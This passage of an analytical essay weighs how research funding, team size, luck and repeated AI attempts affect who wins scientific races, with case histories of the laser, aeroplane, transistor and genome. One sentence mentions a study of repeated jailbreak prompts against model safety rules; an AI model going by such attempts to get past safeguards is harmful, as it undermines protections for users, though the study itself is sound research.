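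Fortin and Currie also asked whether a funder should back one researcher with a double grant or two researchers with ordinary ones. The best paper from the researcher with the double grant would get 58% more citations than the best paper from one ordinary grantee. But it would get 14% fewer than the best paper from a random pair of ordinary grantees, and the pair would write 20% more highly cited papers. Researchers with the same funding differ so much that funding a second one adds more than doubling the first one's grant. For the same reason, March's hypothetical company did better with four separate teams than with one combined project.

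All of these are correlations. They may overstate the effect of money because stronger researchers tend to win larger grants, or understate it because some kinds of research cost more. Two further checks suggest that the true effect is small. Researchers whose grants grew in the next four years did not publish more on average, and those who also held a grant from the health research council, typically a much larger one, did no better than those without one. However, Fortin and Currie had no data on money from other sources.

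The grants were also small. Fortin and Currie saw signs of a threshold at roughly $16,000–25,000 a year, below which funding made no difference. They also cite an analysis of NIH grants in which output stopped rising above about $700,000 a year. Even $700,000 is tiny next to a large company's budget, so these estimates are weak evidence of what billions would buy.

According to the review in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, research groups seem to need about five to eight people to work well, but there is no conclusive evidence that larger groups are more productive per person. Studies of Norwegian microbiology groups and British research units found no relation between size and productivity.

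The benefit of choosing projects well is clearer. NIH reviewers give each application a percentile score, and the agency mostly funds the best-scoring applications first. Among 137,215 grants it funded from 1980 to 2008, a score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers, 19% fewer papers in the top 1% by citations and 14% fewer patents based on the work. These estimates control for the applicant's field, publication record, experience and institution.

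But the reviewers' scores predicted averages much better than individual results. Among grants in the best 20 percentiles, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. The median grant led to 116 citations, but the mean was 291 because a few grants did extremely well. The data cover only funded applications, and they concern which projects got money, not how much each got. They still suggest one reason for diminishing returns. If a funder pays for the best proposals first and its reviewers have some skill, extra money goes to weaker ones.

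### Small teams, large teams and the disruption index

Money also pays for people, so some researchers have studied team size. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The version that *Nature* published in 2019, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covers more than 65 million.

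They relied on the disruption index, which scores a paper by how later authors cite it. To calculate it, one finds every later paper that cites either the original paper or something in its reference list. F is the number that cite only the original, B the number that cite both the original and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only the references. The index is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

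Suppose there are 100 such later papers. If 60 cite only the original, 20 cite both the original and its references, and 20 cite only the references, D is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. D is positive because most papers that cited the original did not also cite the work before it. If the numbers are 10, 60 and 30, D is −0.5, because most papers that cited the original also cited its predecessors. The 1953 paper by Watson and Crick on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. A 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues scores −0.55. It reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that forms at extremely low temperatures, in sodium, soon after another group had made one in rubidium. The work on sodium earned a share of a Nobel Prize, so a paper with a negative score can still be important.

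Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Ten-person teams were 50% more likely than solo authors to write a much-cited paper, but they rarely wrote a highly disruptive one. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers by the same author and controlled for topic, so differences in who joins large teams don't fully explain it.

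Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged major government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. This may be because reviewers prefer safe proposals or because small teams stick to the plan they promised. Evans said in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that funders should "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and back many small, largely separate efforts.

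Critics replied that the index depends too much on how many references a paper has. Watson and Crick cited six works, while the 2001 paper on the human genome, with more than 200 authors, cited 452 and scored −0.017. A longer list makes it more likely that a later paper citing the original will also cite something on the list, which lowers the score. It also increases R, which pushes the score towards zero. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point out that the average *Nature* paper had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Teams also grew over that period, which could produce a false link between team size and disruption. In 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, Petersen and colleagues found that team size had no effect larger than noise, and a slightly positive effect after adjusting for the number of references and citations.

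Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, attributed this to Petersen and colleagues counting only the first five years of citations, because small teams' papers take longer to become widely cited. When they ran the same model on older papers with ten or more years of citations, small teams again scored as more disruptive.

Missing data can also distort the index. If a database lacks a paper's references, B and R are zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) checked 100 papers with a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 did have references. They were criticising a separate 2023 claim that science as a whole has become less disruptive. But older papers have smaller teams and more missing references,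 so the same error could make small teams look more disruptive than they are.

*Nature* published this criticism in August 2026, together with a reply. VUB, the critics' university, says that correcting the errors removes almost the whole decline, although the critics wrote in the published title only that the errors "can partially drive" it. Park, Leahey and Funk, who wrote the 2023 study, report in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline survives in the critics' own statistical model. They also found that about a fifth of the works in the critics' data were not research, including some *For Dummies* guides and Dr. Seuss books.

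*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2025) tested the disputed claim that small teams do more disruptive research. It ran 320 versions of the analysis, each with a different combination of choices that researchers in the dispute had made. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 222 versions and significantly less so in 38. Of the 60 versions that Leibel and Bornmann considered defensible, small teams were more disruptive in 58. But the difference was tiny. A team of two scored about 5% of a standard deviation higher than a team of seven, while a highly disruptive author (one in the top tenth) scored 30% of a standard deviation higher than the typical author.

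Leibel and Bornmann accepted the index, but in October 2026 the dispute turned to the index itself. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, analysed 47 million papers. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had equally long reference lists, larger teams scored as more disruptive. They also proposed a measure that calculates D against one reference at a time and averages the results. Its average rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it was much better than the original index at separating prize-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones.

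Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, showed that the new measure has its own bias. A reference can't produce a negative score if it has fewer than half as many citations as the paper that cites it, which is true of most references in a famous paper. The paper on sodium scores +0.61 on the new measure. Of the 107 Nobel-winning papers that the original index rates as developing earlier work, the new measure rates 106 as disruptive. The new measure probably favours any much-cited paper, and larger teams get more citations, so its high scores for celebrated papers are weak evidence that it measures disruption.

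Lin and colleagues' evidence is also limited. They compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that those by larger teams were more likely to be in the bottom 5% for disruption. This shows that large teams more often write papers that strongly develop earlier work, but they could still write disruptive ones just as often.

All these results, including Huang and Xie's, are correlations. If team size affects disruption at all, the effect is too small to help predict which of two teams will make a breakthrough.

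### Luck within a career

Fortin and Currie found that a researcher's earlier impact was the best predictor of their later impact, whatever happened to their funding. This could reflect ability, and looking at whole careers is one way to separate ability from luck.

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, studied the publications of 2,887 physicists and of scientists in several other fields. They found that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers. For someone who writes 40 papers, it has a one-in-four chance of being among the last ten. Scientists often do their best-known work when they are young, mainly because they write more papers then, and each paper is in effect another chance of a hit.

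If luck were the only other factor, scientists with equally many papers would have similar records apart from chance. They don't, so Sinatra and colleagues gave each scientist a constant, Q, and modelled the impact of each paper as

impact = Q × p

where p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. To estimate Q, one averages the logarithms of the citations to a scientist's papers, subtracts the average logarithm of p and raises e to the result, as *Author Impact* (2020) explains. Q stays stable over a career and helps to predict later citations and prizes.

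A modest difference in Q matters a lot for exceptional results. Suppose the natural logarithm of p follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If an ordinary scientist has a 1% chance of a hit with each paper, a scientist with twice the Q has about a 5% chance. The second scientist can expect as many hits from 20 papers as the first can from 100, though any one paper will probably still miss.

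It is less clear that Q measures talent. Q is calculated from citations, so it would include any lasting advantage that attracts them, such as a famous name or a well-equipped laboratory. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that chance alone could produce the same pattern if authors copy some of their references from other papers, because papers that already have citations then gain more. Q may also not fully explain how a career unfolds. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) reports that people's best works tend to cluster in a particular period, which a constant Q would not predict.

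### How a lucky grant leads to more money

Luck also affects who gets the money. In one Australian funding round, 620 medical research proposals won grants. When analysts allowed for random differences between reviewers' scores, they found that 59% of those proposals would sometimes have been rejected.

Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) compared young Dutch researchers who had scored just above the cut-off for an early-career grant with others who had scored just below it. Small differences in review largely decided who won. Over the following eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers. Bol and colleagues found no evidence that the winners' achievements with the first grant explained the gap. Winning the grant seems to have helped in itself, and part of the gap arose because losers applied for other grants less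 often.

Merton called this kind of advantage the Matthew effect, and *Gender gaps in research productivity and recognition among elite scientists* cites the Dutch study as evidence for it. In Merton's example, readers choose papers by the author's reputation, so two equally good papers may get very different amounts of credit.

The comparison around the cut-off is the closest thing to an experiment in this section, but it measures how funding affects later funding, not how it affects discoveries. For a forecaster, it means that the best-funded team may have a large and growing financial advantage even if it is only slightly better than its rivals, or no better.

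### Returns and the cost of entry

Fortin and Currie's results support values of b from about 0.2 to 1, or about 0.2 to 0.4 for the most influential papers. The table shows what these values would mean for a leader with four times the money of each rival, if success rates grow in the same way and one success is enough to win.

| b | Leader's speed relative to each rival | Chance of finishing first against eight rivals | Chance against two rivals |
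|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 times | 14% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 20% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 3 times | 27% | 60% |
| 1 | 4 times | 33% | 67% |

With no advantage, the leader would have an 11% chance against eight rivals, so at the low end of the range, four times the money adds only about three percentage points. These figures are rough because they apply a pattern across individual grant-holders to competing organisations and leave out the advantage a faster team gains when a race has many steps.

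They also assume that every rival can do the work. The researchers Fortin and Currie studied could all run a laboratory on a modest grant, but *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* points out that some research needs large telescopes, particle accelerators or supercomputers. More recently, training the largest AI models has also required expensive computing power. A team that can't afford the equipment it needs has no chance of success, and a little more money doesn't help unless it is enough to cover the equipment.

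In such fields, the number of organisations that can afford to enter can matter more than the exact value of b. If b is 0.5 and only two of the eight rivals can afford the equipment, the leader's chance rises from 20% to 50%. Entry costs can also fall, as they did for the discovery of X-rays once most physics laboratories had the necessary tubes. A leader who relied on high entry costs then faces many more rivals.

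## Races the better-funded side lost, and races it won

In theory, a team with four times the money of each of eight rivals will probably lose a race that needs one success and may well win a race that needs ten. Real races are less tidy than this, but those to build the laser, the aeroplane and the transistor and to sequence the human genome each had a richer and a poorer side. Enough is known about all four to compare the competitors' money and approaches, the hard steps they still faced, and how soon somebody else succeeded independently.

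### The laser

In a laser, light of the right colour can make an atom that has absorbed energy release it as more light, in step with the first. If a material has more atoms in the high-energy state than in the lower state they fall back to, light bouncing between two mirrors grows stronger with each pass and comes out as a narrow beam.

Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, built a microwave version of the laser, the maser, in 1954. In December 1958 he and Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, published a paper that explained how to do the same with light. Other laboratories then knew the principle but still needed a material that worked and a way to put enough energy into it, which made this close to a one-step race.

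*The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg, 1988) describes the American groups that had started serious work on lasers before July 1960, including those that lost the race. It covers at least eight organisations. Columbia spent Air Force money on potassium vapour. Bell Labs ran several projects at once, including work on gases and dark ruby. It also worked on other crystals and a semiconductor, according to *Bell Labs and the ruby laser* (Nelson, Collins and Kaiser, 2010), written by three of its veterans. TRG, a defence contractor with about a hundred employees, asked the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) for $300,000 and received $999,000.

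Theodore Maiman, at Hughes Research Laboratories in California, had far less money. His widow told Rigby (*And then there was light*, 2010) that Hughes had promised him $50,000 and nine months if he first delivered a maser for the Army. The money had to cover salaries as well as equipment, according to *The light fantastic* (SPIE, 2000), which draws on an interview with Maiman. He began in earnest around September 1959, when he learned at a conference how badly the others were doing. Columbia's potassium vapour, for example, was blackening the glass and attacking the seals.

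Maiman chose ruby, which he knew from his work on masers. At the same conference Schawlow dismissed pink ruby, the pale kind, partly because it would need so much energy. Nearly all of its atoms start in the lowest energy state and fall back to it when they emit light, so a laser would have to lift more than half of them out. Materials whose atoms fall to a nearly empty state need much less energy. The other reason was an estimate by Irwin Wieder of Westinghouse that ruby gave out only one photon for every hundred it absorbed.

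Maiman had trained Wieder at Stanford and at first believed his measurement that ruby was 1% efficient. He looked for other materials, found none, and went back to ruby to learn where the energy was going. He measured an efficiency of about 75%. (Hecht, in *The Discovery of the Laser*, says nearly 100%.) But Nelson and colleagues report that in December 1959, five months before Maiman's laser worked, Schawlow and two coworkers at Bell Labs also found that pale ruby was efficient. Maiman had to check the 1% figure, but that can't be the whole reason he won.

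Maiman also settled for a short pulse, though most of his rivals wanted a continuous beam. He had calculated that even the brightest continuous lamp would give him a margin of only 5–10%, and a photographic flash lamp is far brighter for an instant. According to Rigby, he got the idea from an article about such lamps, while APS's *Hughes Research Laboratories* credits his assistant Charles Asawa with the idea of using pulses. The most powerful lamps were coils, so Maiman put a fingertip-sized ruby inside one and a polished metal cylinder around both. On 16 May 1960, once the voltage passed 950, the red light became much brighter and died away faster, as he had predicted.

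TRG had twenty times as much money but could not use its best person, Gordon Gould, whose ideas were the basis of its contract. Gould, a former Columbia student, had written down a laser design in a notarised notebook in November 1957. The Pentagon classified the project and then refused him a security clearance because of his past involvement with communists. Hecht, in *The First Time the Laser Was Classified*, traces the secrecy to an argument between ARPA and Bell Labs, and says it delayed both.

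It is harder to say how close the runner-up was. Hughes announced the laser on 7 July. Within three weeks TRG had built a ruby laser from press reports, and Bell Labs had one by 1 August, although the best-known press photograph showed a different laser from the one that had worked first. Both were copies, so they show little about how far behind the two groups had been. Two IBM physicists got a laser working in late November, after switching to Maiman's kind of lamp.

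The gas laser that Ali Javan's group at Bell Labs made on 12 or 13 December 1960 (accounts differ) is a better guide to how long the laser would have taken without Maiman. It used helium and neon excited by an electric current, was the first continuous laser, and reportedly cost Bell Labs $2 million over two years. Javan had settled on the design long before Maiman succeeded in May 1960, so if Maiman had failed, somebody would probably have made a laser within about seven months. It might have taken a little longer, because the Hughes announcement, according to Rigby, gave the whole field new money and conviction.

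Nelson and colleagues think Maiman deserves credit for the first laser but note that his first device didn't produce the narrow beam people now associate with lasers. He produced one on 20 July with better crystals, still twelve days ahead of Bell Labs.

The $50,000 usually quoted for Maiman's laser makes his win look like a bigger upset than it was. The Army had already paid for the work that taught him about ruby, and he learned what to check from his rivals' papers and conference talks. Bell Labs also got results from its spending, making the first continuous ruby laser in 1961 and the first carbon-dioxide laser in 1964. Even if one of eight organisations had been four times as fast as each of the others, it would have had only a 36% chance of being first.

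### The aeroplane

Samuel Langley was Secretary of the Smithsonian Institution and one of the best-known scientists in America. In 1896 his unmanned, 25-pound steam-powered model aircraft flew 3,300 feet. The War Department then agreed to provide $50,000 for a machine that could carry a person. *Winning Without Subsidies* (Grinder and Cooper, 2017) lists a chief engineer, seven machinists and three carpenters on his staff by late 1900. Money from the Smithsonian brought the total to $73,000, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*.

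Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers in Dayton, Ohio, spent less than $1,000, not counting their own labour, which was most of the real cost. Langley paid his machinists and carpenters about $80 a month each, and at that wage two men working full time for four years would have cost under $8,000. Even with that labour included, Langley spent about eight times as much as the brothers.

Other well-funded people had failed before him. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wright brothers mention Hiram Maxim, who gave up after spending $100,000, and Clément Ader, who built a machine at the French government's expense. They also mention Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher, who experimented with gliders on much smaller budgets and died in crashes.

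Langley and Maxim concentrated on power. Langley believed that a faster machine needed less power, an idea that Peter Jakab, a curator quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*, calls fundamentally flawed. To carry a person, Langley simply enlarged his model, although the strain on a structure grows much faster than its size. The enlarged machine's tail and rudder gave a pilot little control.

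The Wrights thought it wasteful to put costly machinery on wings "which no one knew how to manage", so they began with control. They learned to twist the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other, which let the pilot correct a tilt. They practised on gliders, and when their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift that the published tables predicted, they stopped trusting the tables and made their own. They measured nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, using a small wind tunnel and homemade instruments.

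The brothers based a new glider on these results and flew it nearly 1,000 times in the autumn of 1902. They then treated propellers as wings that travel in a spiral, and designed a pair that turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed. Most of the engine makers they wrote to were too busy to help, so they and their mechanic built a 12-horsepower engine themselves.

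Langley's full-size machine fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. On 17 December the Wrights made four flights, the longest of which lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet.

This race had at least four hard steps (lift, control, propellers and a light engine), so the faster team should have been almost certain to win. The Wrights, the poorer team, were faster because their trials were cheap and they learned something from each one. A bad wing shape in the wind tunnel cost almost nothing, and a bad landing in a glider usually meant minor repairs. Langley made two attempts with his full-size machine, and each risked a pilot and years of work. The number of trials a team can make usually depends on its resources, but here it depended more on its method.

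Langley's machine was not about to fly, even though its last failed attempt came only nine days before the Wrights' flight. The next person to make a public powered flight was Alberto Santos-Dumont, in Paris in late 1906, almost three years after the Wrights. Even that wasn't entirely independent, because French experimenters had already heard about the Wrights' gliders from the brothers' friend Octave Chanute, an engineer. The Wrights' lead was the largest in these four races.

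### The transistor

A transistor uses a small electrical signal to control a larger one, as vacuum tubes did, but in a solid crystal. In the spring of 1945, Heinrich Welker, a physicist working on German radar, and William Shockley's colleagues at Bell Labs each tried to make one by using an electric field to control the current through a strip of semiconductor (a material that conducts electricity moderately well). Riordan (2005), in *How Europe Missed The Transistor*, reports that both found almost no effect.

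John Bardeen of Bell Labs suggested that the attempt had failed because electrons trapped on the surface were blocking the field, and he and Walter Brattain set out to study them. On 8 December 1947 Brattain replaced his silicon with a slab of germanium, of a type that a Purdue University group had developed for wartime radar. According to Riordan and Hoddeson (1997), the new setup amplified power by a factor of 330, but only with the opposite voltage to the one they had expected. According to the Computer History Museum's *1947*, eight days later the two had a working amplifier with a pair of gold contacts pressed close together on germanium.

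Another German physicist, Herbert Mataré, had come across the key effect during the war. When two metal points touched a crystal less than a tenth of a millimetre apart, the voltage on one sometimes changed the current through the other. He had no time to follow it up. In January 1945 his laboratory's staff fled the Russian advance and burned its records. In 1946 he and Welker moved to Paris, where they worked in a two-storey suburban house making rectifiers, which turn alternating current into direct current. Mataré could not return to the effect until production was under way in late 1947. He got consistent amplification in June 1948, using purer germanium from Welker.

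Bell Labs kept its transistor secret until 30 June 1948, so the Paris invention, which came six months after Bell's, was independent. Comparable spending figures are hard to find, but the difference was obviously large. IEEE Spectrum's *Brothers of Invention* says Mataré and Welker worked without the resources of the world's premier research laboratory. Money probably helped Bell Labs most by letting its scientists study a failed experiment for as long as they needed. Mataré had a production line to run, and once he was free of it he needed only a few months.

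Bell Labs also worried about Purdue, whose germanium it was using. Bray, who joined the Purdue group as a student in 1943, later investigated why it had missed the transistor, and described the discovery as serendipitous (Bray 1997). With one group so close behind, or two if Purdue is counted generously, this looks like one of the independent, near-simultaneous discoveries that occur in popular fields. Bell Labs, the rich laboratory, won, but it might have lost if it had been half a year slower.

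Resources mattered more afterwards. By mid-1949 the Paris group was making thousands of its devices for the French telephone system, according to the Computer History Museum's *1948*, and a French technical journal judged them more reliable than the American ones. But the French government was more interested in nuclear power, support faded, and both physicists left. Shockley's junction transistor, also from Bell Labs, soon replaced the point-contact kind that both teams had invented.

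### The human genome

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort led by the United States and Britain, began in 1990. It planned to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would do it in three years for about a tenth of the cost.

Celera hoped to save time and money by skipping the public project's first step, which was to map the genome. Sequencing machines at the time could read only about 500 letters of DNA at once. The public project therefore cut the genome into pieces of around 150,000 letters and worked out how they fitted together, then broke up each piece, read the fragments and reassembled them. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and used a computer to assemble 27 million fragments. Critics doubted that this would work, because about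 half of the human genome consists of repeated sequences that are easy to confuse. Celera and its academic partners first tried the method on the much smaller genome of the fruit fly, and published the result in March 2000.

The public side responded by speeding up. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for much of the work, increased its funding within days of Venter's announcement. The consortium then brought forward its target for a rough draft to 2001, and later to the spring of 2000. Lee and Wilde's model predicts this response when competitors pay for research as they go.

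The race to sequence the human genome ended in a near tie. Jim Kent, a graduate student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, took about a month to write the program that assembled the public project's draft. The program finished on 22 June 2000, three days before the private company Celera completed its first assembly. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June and published them in the same week of February 2001. The public project produced a far more complete sequence in 2003.

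Celera started later than the public Human Genome Project, but the usual comparison of its $300 million with the project's $3 billion exaggerates the funding gap. The larger sum paid for 13 years of mapping, new technology and work on other species. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has estimated that the rough draft cost about $300 million worldwide, so the two sides spent roughly the same on that part of the work.

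Celera, which started later, also benefited from free access to its rival's results. The public laboratories posted new sequence online within about a day, while Celera sold access to its own. Celera's published draft used enough of its own data to cover the genome five times, plus enough public data to cover it almost three more times. In 2002 leaders of the public project argued that Celera had therefore not shown its method could work alone, but Celera's scientists disagreed.

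Few hard steps remained by 1998. Most of the work was routine, and there was an enormous amount of it, so luck on any one fragment hardly mattered and progress depended on how many machines each side could run. When both sides have similar resources for this kind of work, a close finish is likely.

### The four races side by side

| Race | First to succeed | Main rivals | Hard steps left | Next independent success |
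|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | Maiman at Hughes, about $50,000 | TRG, $999,000; Bell Labs, about $2 million for the gas laser | About one | About 7 months later |
| Aeroplane | Wright brothers, under $1,000 plus their labour | Langley, $73,000 | At least four | Almost 3 years later |
| Transistor | Bell Labs, much the richer side | Mataré and Welker in Paris | Several | 6 months later |
| Human genome (draft) | Public project by three days | Celera, with a similar budget for the draft | Few, but a vast amount of routine work | Effectively a tie |

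The better-funded side did worst when it backed the wrong approach or when nobody knew which approach was right. It did better when the work was mostly a matter of scale, or when it could afford to pursue a puzzle for years. This matches what we would expect from the arithmetic, but there are only four races, and they differ in so many ways that they could easily support other explanations too.

### Why famous upsets can't give a rate

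The poorer side won two of these four races, lost one and tied one. These races are famous partly because of who won, so their results don't mean that poorer teams win half the time.

Suppose the richest team wins 80 of every 100 races and a poorer one wins the other 20, and writers retell half of the upsets but only a tenth of the expected results. Readers will hear of ten upsets and eight expected wins, and conclude that money is a slight disadvantage. Both retelling rates are invented, but any strong preference for retelling upsets has this effect.

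Poorer teams that fail leave even less of a record. Historians know about Langley's crashes because he was famous and reporters were watching. The Wright brothers' account covers most of their unsuccessful predecessors with the phrase "Chanute and many others", and few people now could name them. This matters especially to anyone thinking of backing a small team, because they need to know that team's chance of winning. Stories about upsets illustrate the chance that some small team wins. In the earlier example of a leader four times as fast as each of eight rivals, that chance is 67%, but any particular rival wins only 8% of the time.

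Retellings also tend to understate the winner's budget. The Wrights' $1,000 leaves out their labour, Maiman's $50,000 leaves out the maser work that taught him about ruby, and Celera's $300 million leaves out the public data it used. The losers' costs are often counted in full or overstated. The $3 billion cited for the public genome project, for example, covers much more than its race with Celera.

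To estimate how often the richest team wins, researchers would need to choose the problems before anyone solved them, or at least without regard to who solved them. For each problem, they would record every team that tried and its starting resources and approach, then follow the teams until one succeeded or all gave up. They would keep unsolved problems in the sample. For past races, researchers could draw inventions at random from a broad list and identify the competitors from grant files, company archives and patents, though they would still miss many failed teams.

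Nobody appears to have done this for breakthroughs in general. The best-known attempt to go beyond anecdotes is *The Sources of Invention*, a 1958 book by John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman. It examined some sixty important twentieth-century inventions and credited more than half of them to individuals. Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, an essay hostile to government research, says the book disproved the myth that only large, planned teams can produce important inventions. The book is evidence against that extreme claim, but it started from successful inventions, so it can't show how often individuals succeed. If a hundred lone inventors tried for every laboratory that did, they could make half of all inventions even though each had a much lower chance of success than a laboratory.

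Some narrower records include losers. Lerner's study followed competing firms across the disk drive industry, and Cockburn and Henderson had access to drug companies' internal data on both failed and successful programmes. The Protein Data Bank keeps structures solved by teams that came second, but it doesn't record budgets and leaves out teams that gave up early.

Prize contests come closest to the ideal, because the entrants register before anyone has won. The Ansari X Prize, for the first private team to fly a reusable crewed craft to space twice within two weeks, attracted 26 teams. The 2004 winner had more than $20 million from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, probably more than any other entrant had. Records of a few dozen such contests, with every team's budget, would make a reasonable sample of races towards a stated goal. But organisers tend to choose problems they think somebody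 can solve, so we would learn little from the sample about problems as uncertain as the laser was in 1958.

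## Searches run by AI systems

The Wright brothers beat a richer rival partly because they could test a wing shape for almost nothing. AI models make some other kinds of trial cheap. Anyone with enough compute can run a model on the same problem a thousand times without hiring another researcher. The value of these attempts depends on how likely each one is to succeed and whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

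### What repeated attempts buy

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave language models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in open-source software, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. With 250 attempts, this weaker model beat the best system of the time, which fixed 43% with a single attempt. Today's models are much better, but the scores matter less here than the gain from repeated attempts.

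After 250 attempts, 44% of the faults remained unfixed. If every fault had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, the expected share fixed would be 82% after ten attempts and more than 99% after thirty. On average, each doubling of the attempts added only about five percentage points to the share fixed.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why. Each problem has its own chance p of being solved in a single attempt, so the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. The researchers confirmed this on 128 mathematics problems and on prompts designed to get past a model's safety rules. The average failure rate over many problems falls more slowly than exponentially because some problems have a tiny chance of being solved in any one attempt.

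After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the problems whose p is well above 1/k, and almost certainly not solved those whose p is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If that share is proportional to a power of 1/k, then

unsolved share ≈ constant × k^(−c)

This is a power law, and c describes how many very hard problems the set contains. If c is 0.5, the team needs four times as many attempts to halve the unsolved share. If c is 0.3, it needs ten times as many.

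The table shows how this works in an invented set of problems. A quarter of them have a 50% chance of being solved per attempt, a quarter 5%, a quarter 0.5% and a quarter 0.05%.

| Attempts at each problem | Chance of solving one problem with 5% odds | Share of the whole set solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 36% |
| 100 | 99% | 61% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 85% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts solves about another quarter of the set, so each gain of that size takes ten times as many attempts as the one before.

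Breakthroughs tend to come from problems where p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is tiny. If p is one in a million, a thousand attempts have a 0.1% chance of success and ten thousand have a 1% chance, so a team with ten times the compute is about ten times as likely to succeed. A better model raises p. If a new model raises it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of success, and a team with the old model would need about 100,000 attempts to match that. More compute doesn't help a model that can never produce the necessary idea, because its p is zero.

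### Knowing which attempt worked

One right answer among 250 is useful only if somebody can pick it out. Brown and colleagues note that more attempts directly improve performance in fields such as coding and formal proof, where a program can check the answers.

When correct answers are rare, a checker must accept very few wrong ones. Suppose a model gets a problem right once in 1,000 attempts, and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker will accept about one correct answer and ten wrong ones. More attempts won't improve that ratio.

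Mathematics has an unusually reliable check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. A mathematician still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one people care about, but that is far less work than reading the proof.

Much research has no such check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify. In their first tests, leading AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected". Rejection is a rough measure, because reviewers also reject many papers written by people. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

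Experimental scientists have to test their ideas against nature, which limits how fast they can work. Matt Pines, who runs the startup Physical Superintelligence, makes this point about physics in UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. Florey's group had to wait for results from its mice, and if an AI model had proposed a thousand promising moulds, the group would still have had to test them.

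### Three results from 2026

HAWK is an experimental scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message is authentic. A team that included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica designed it to withstand quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. One researcher had worked on the attack with Claude Mythos Preview. Several copies of the model took about 60 hours to develop and verify it, at a cost of roughly $100,000, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). The researcher mostly managed the project and checked computations,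 which required little expertise in cryptography.

The researcher had to be stubborn. Willison (2026) reprints some of the prompts, including a complaint that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". In others, the researcher rejects easier targets and insists on something worth publishing. A model that gives up early has a nearly zero chance of success (p), so this persistence may have mattered as much as the compute.

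HAWK was still under review, and reviewers expect to find weaknesses at that stage. Researchers completely broke an earlier candidate in about an hour on a laptop. The project that found the weakness in HAWK also produced an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) calls the two results "very different in quality".

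The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, from 2008, is roughly that if the values of a low-degree polynomial vary enough, at least one of its inputs must have a large influence on the result. If this is true, quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on problems without special structure, at least when speed is measured by how few times a computer has to read the input.

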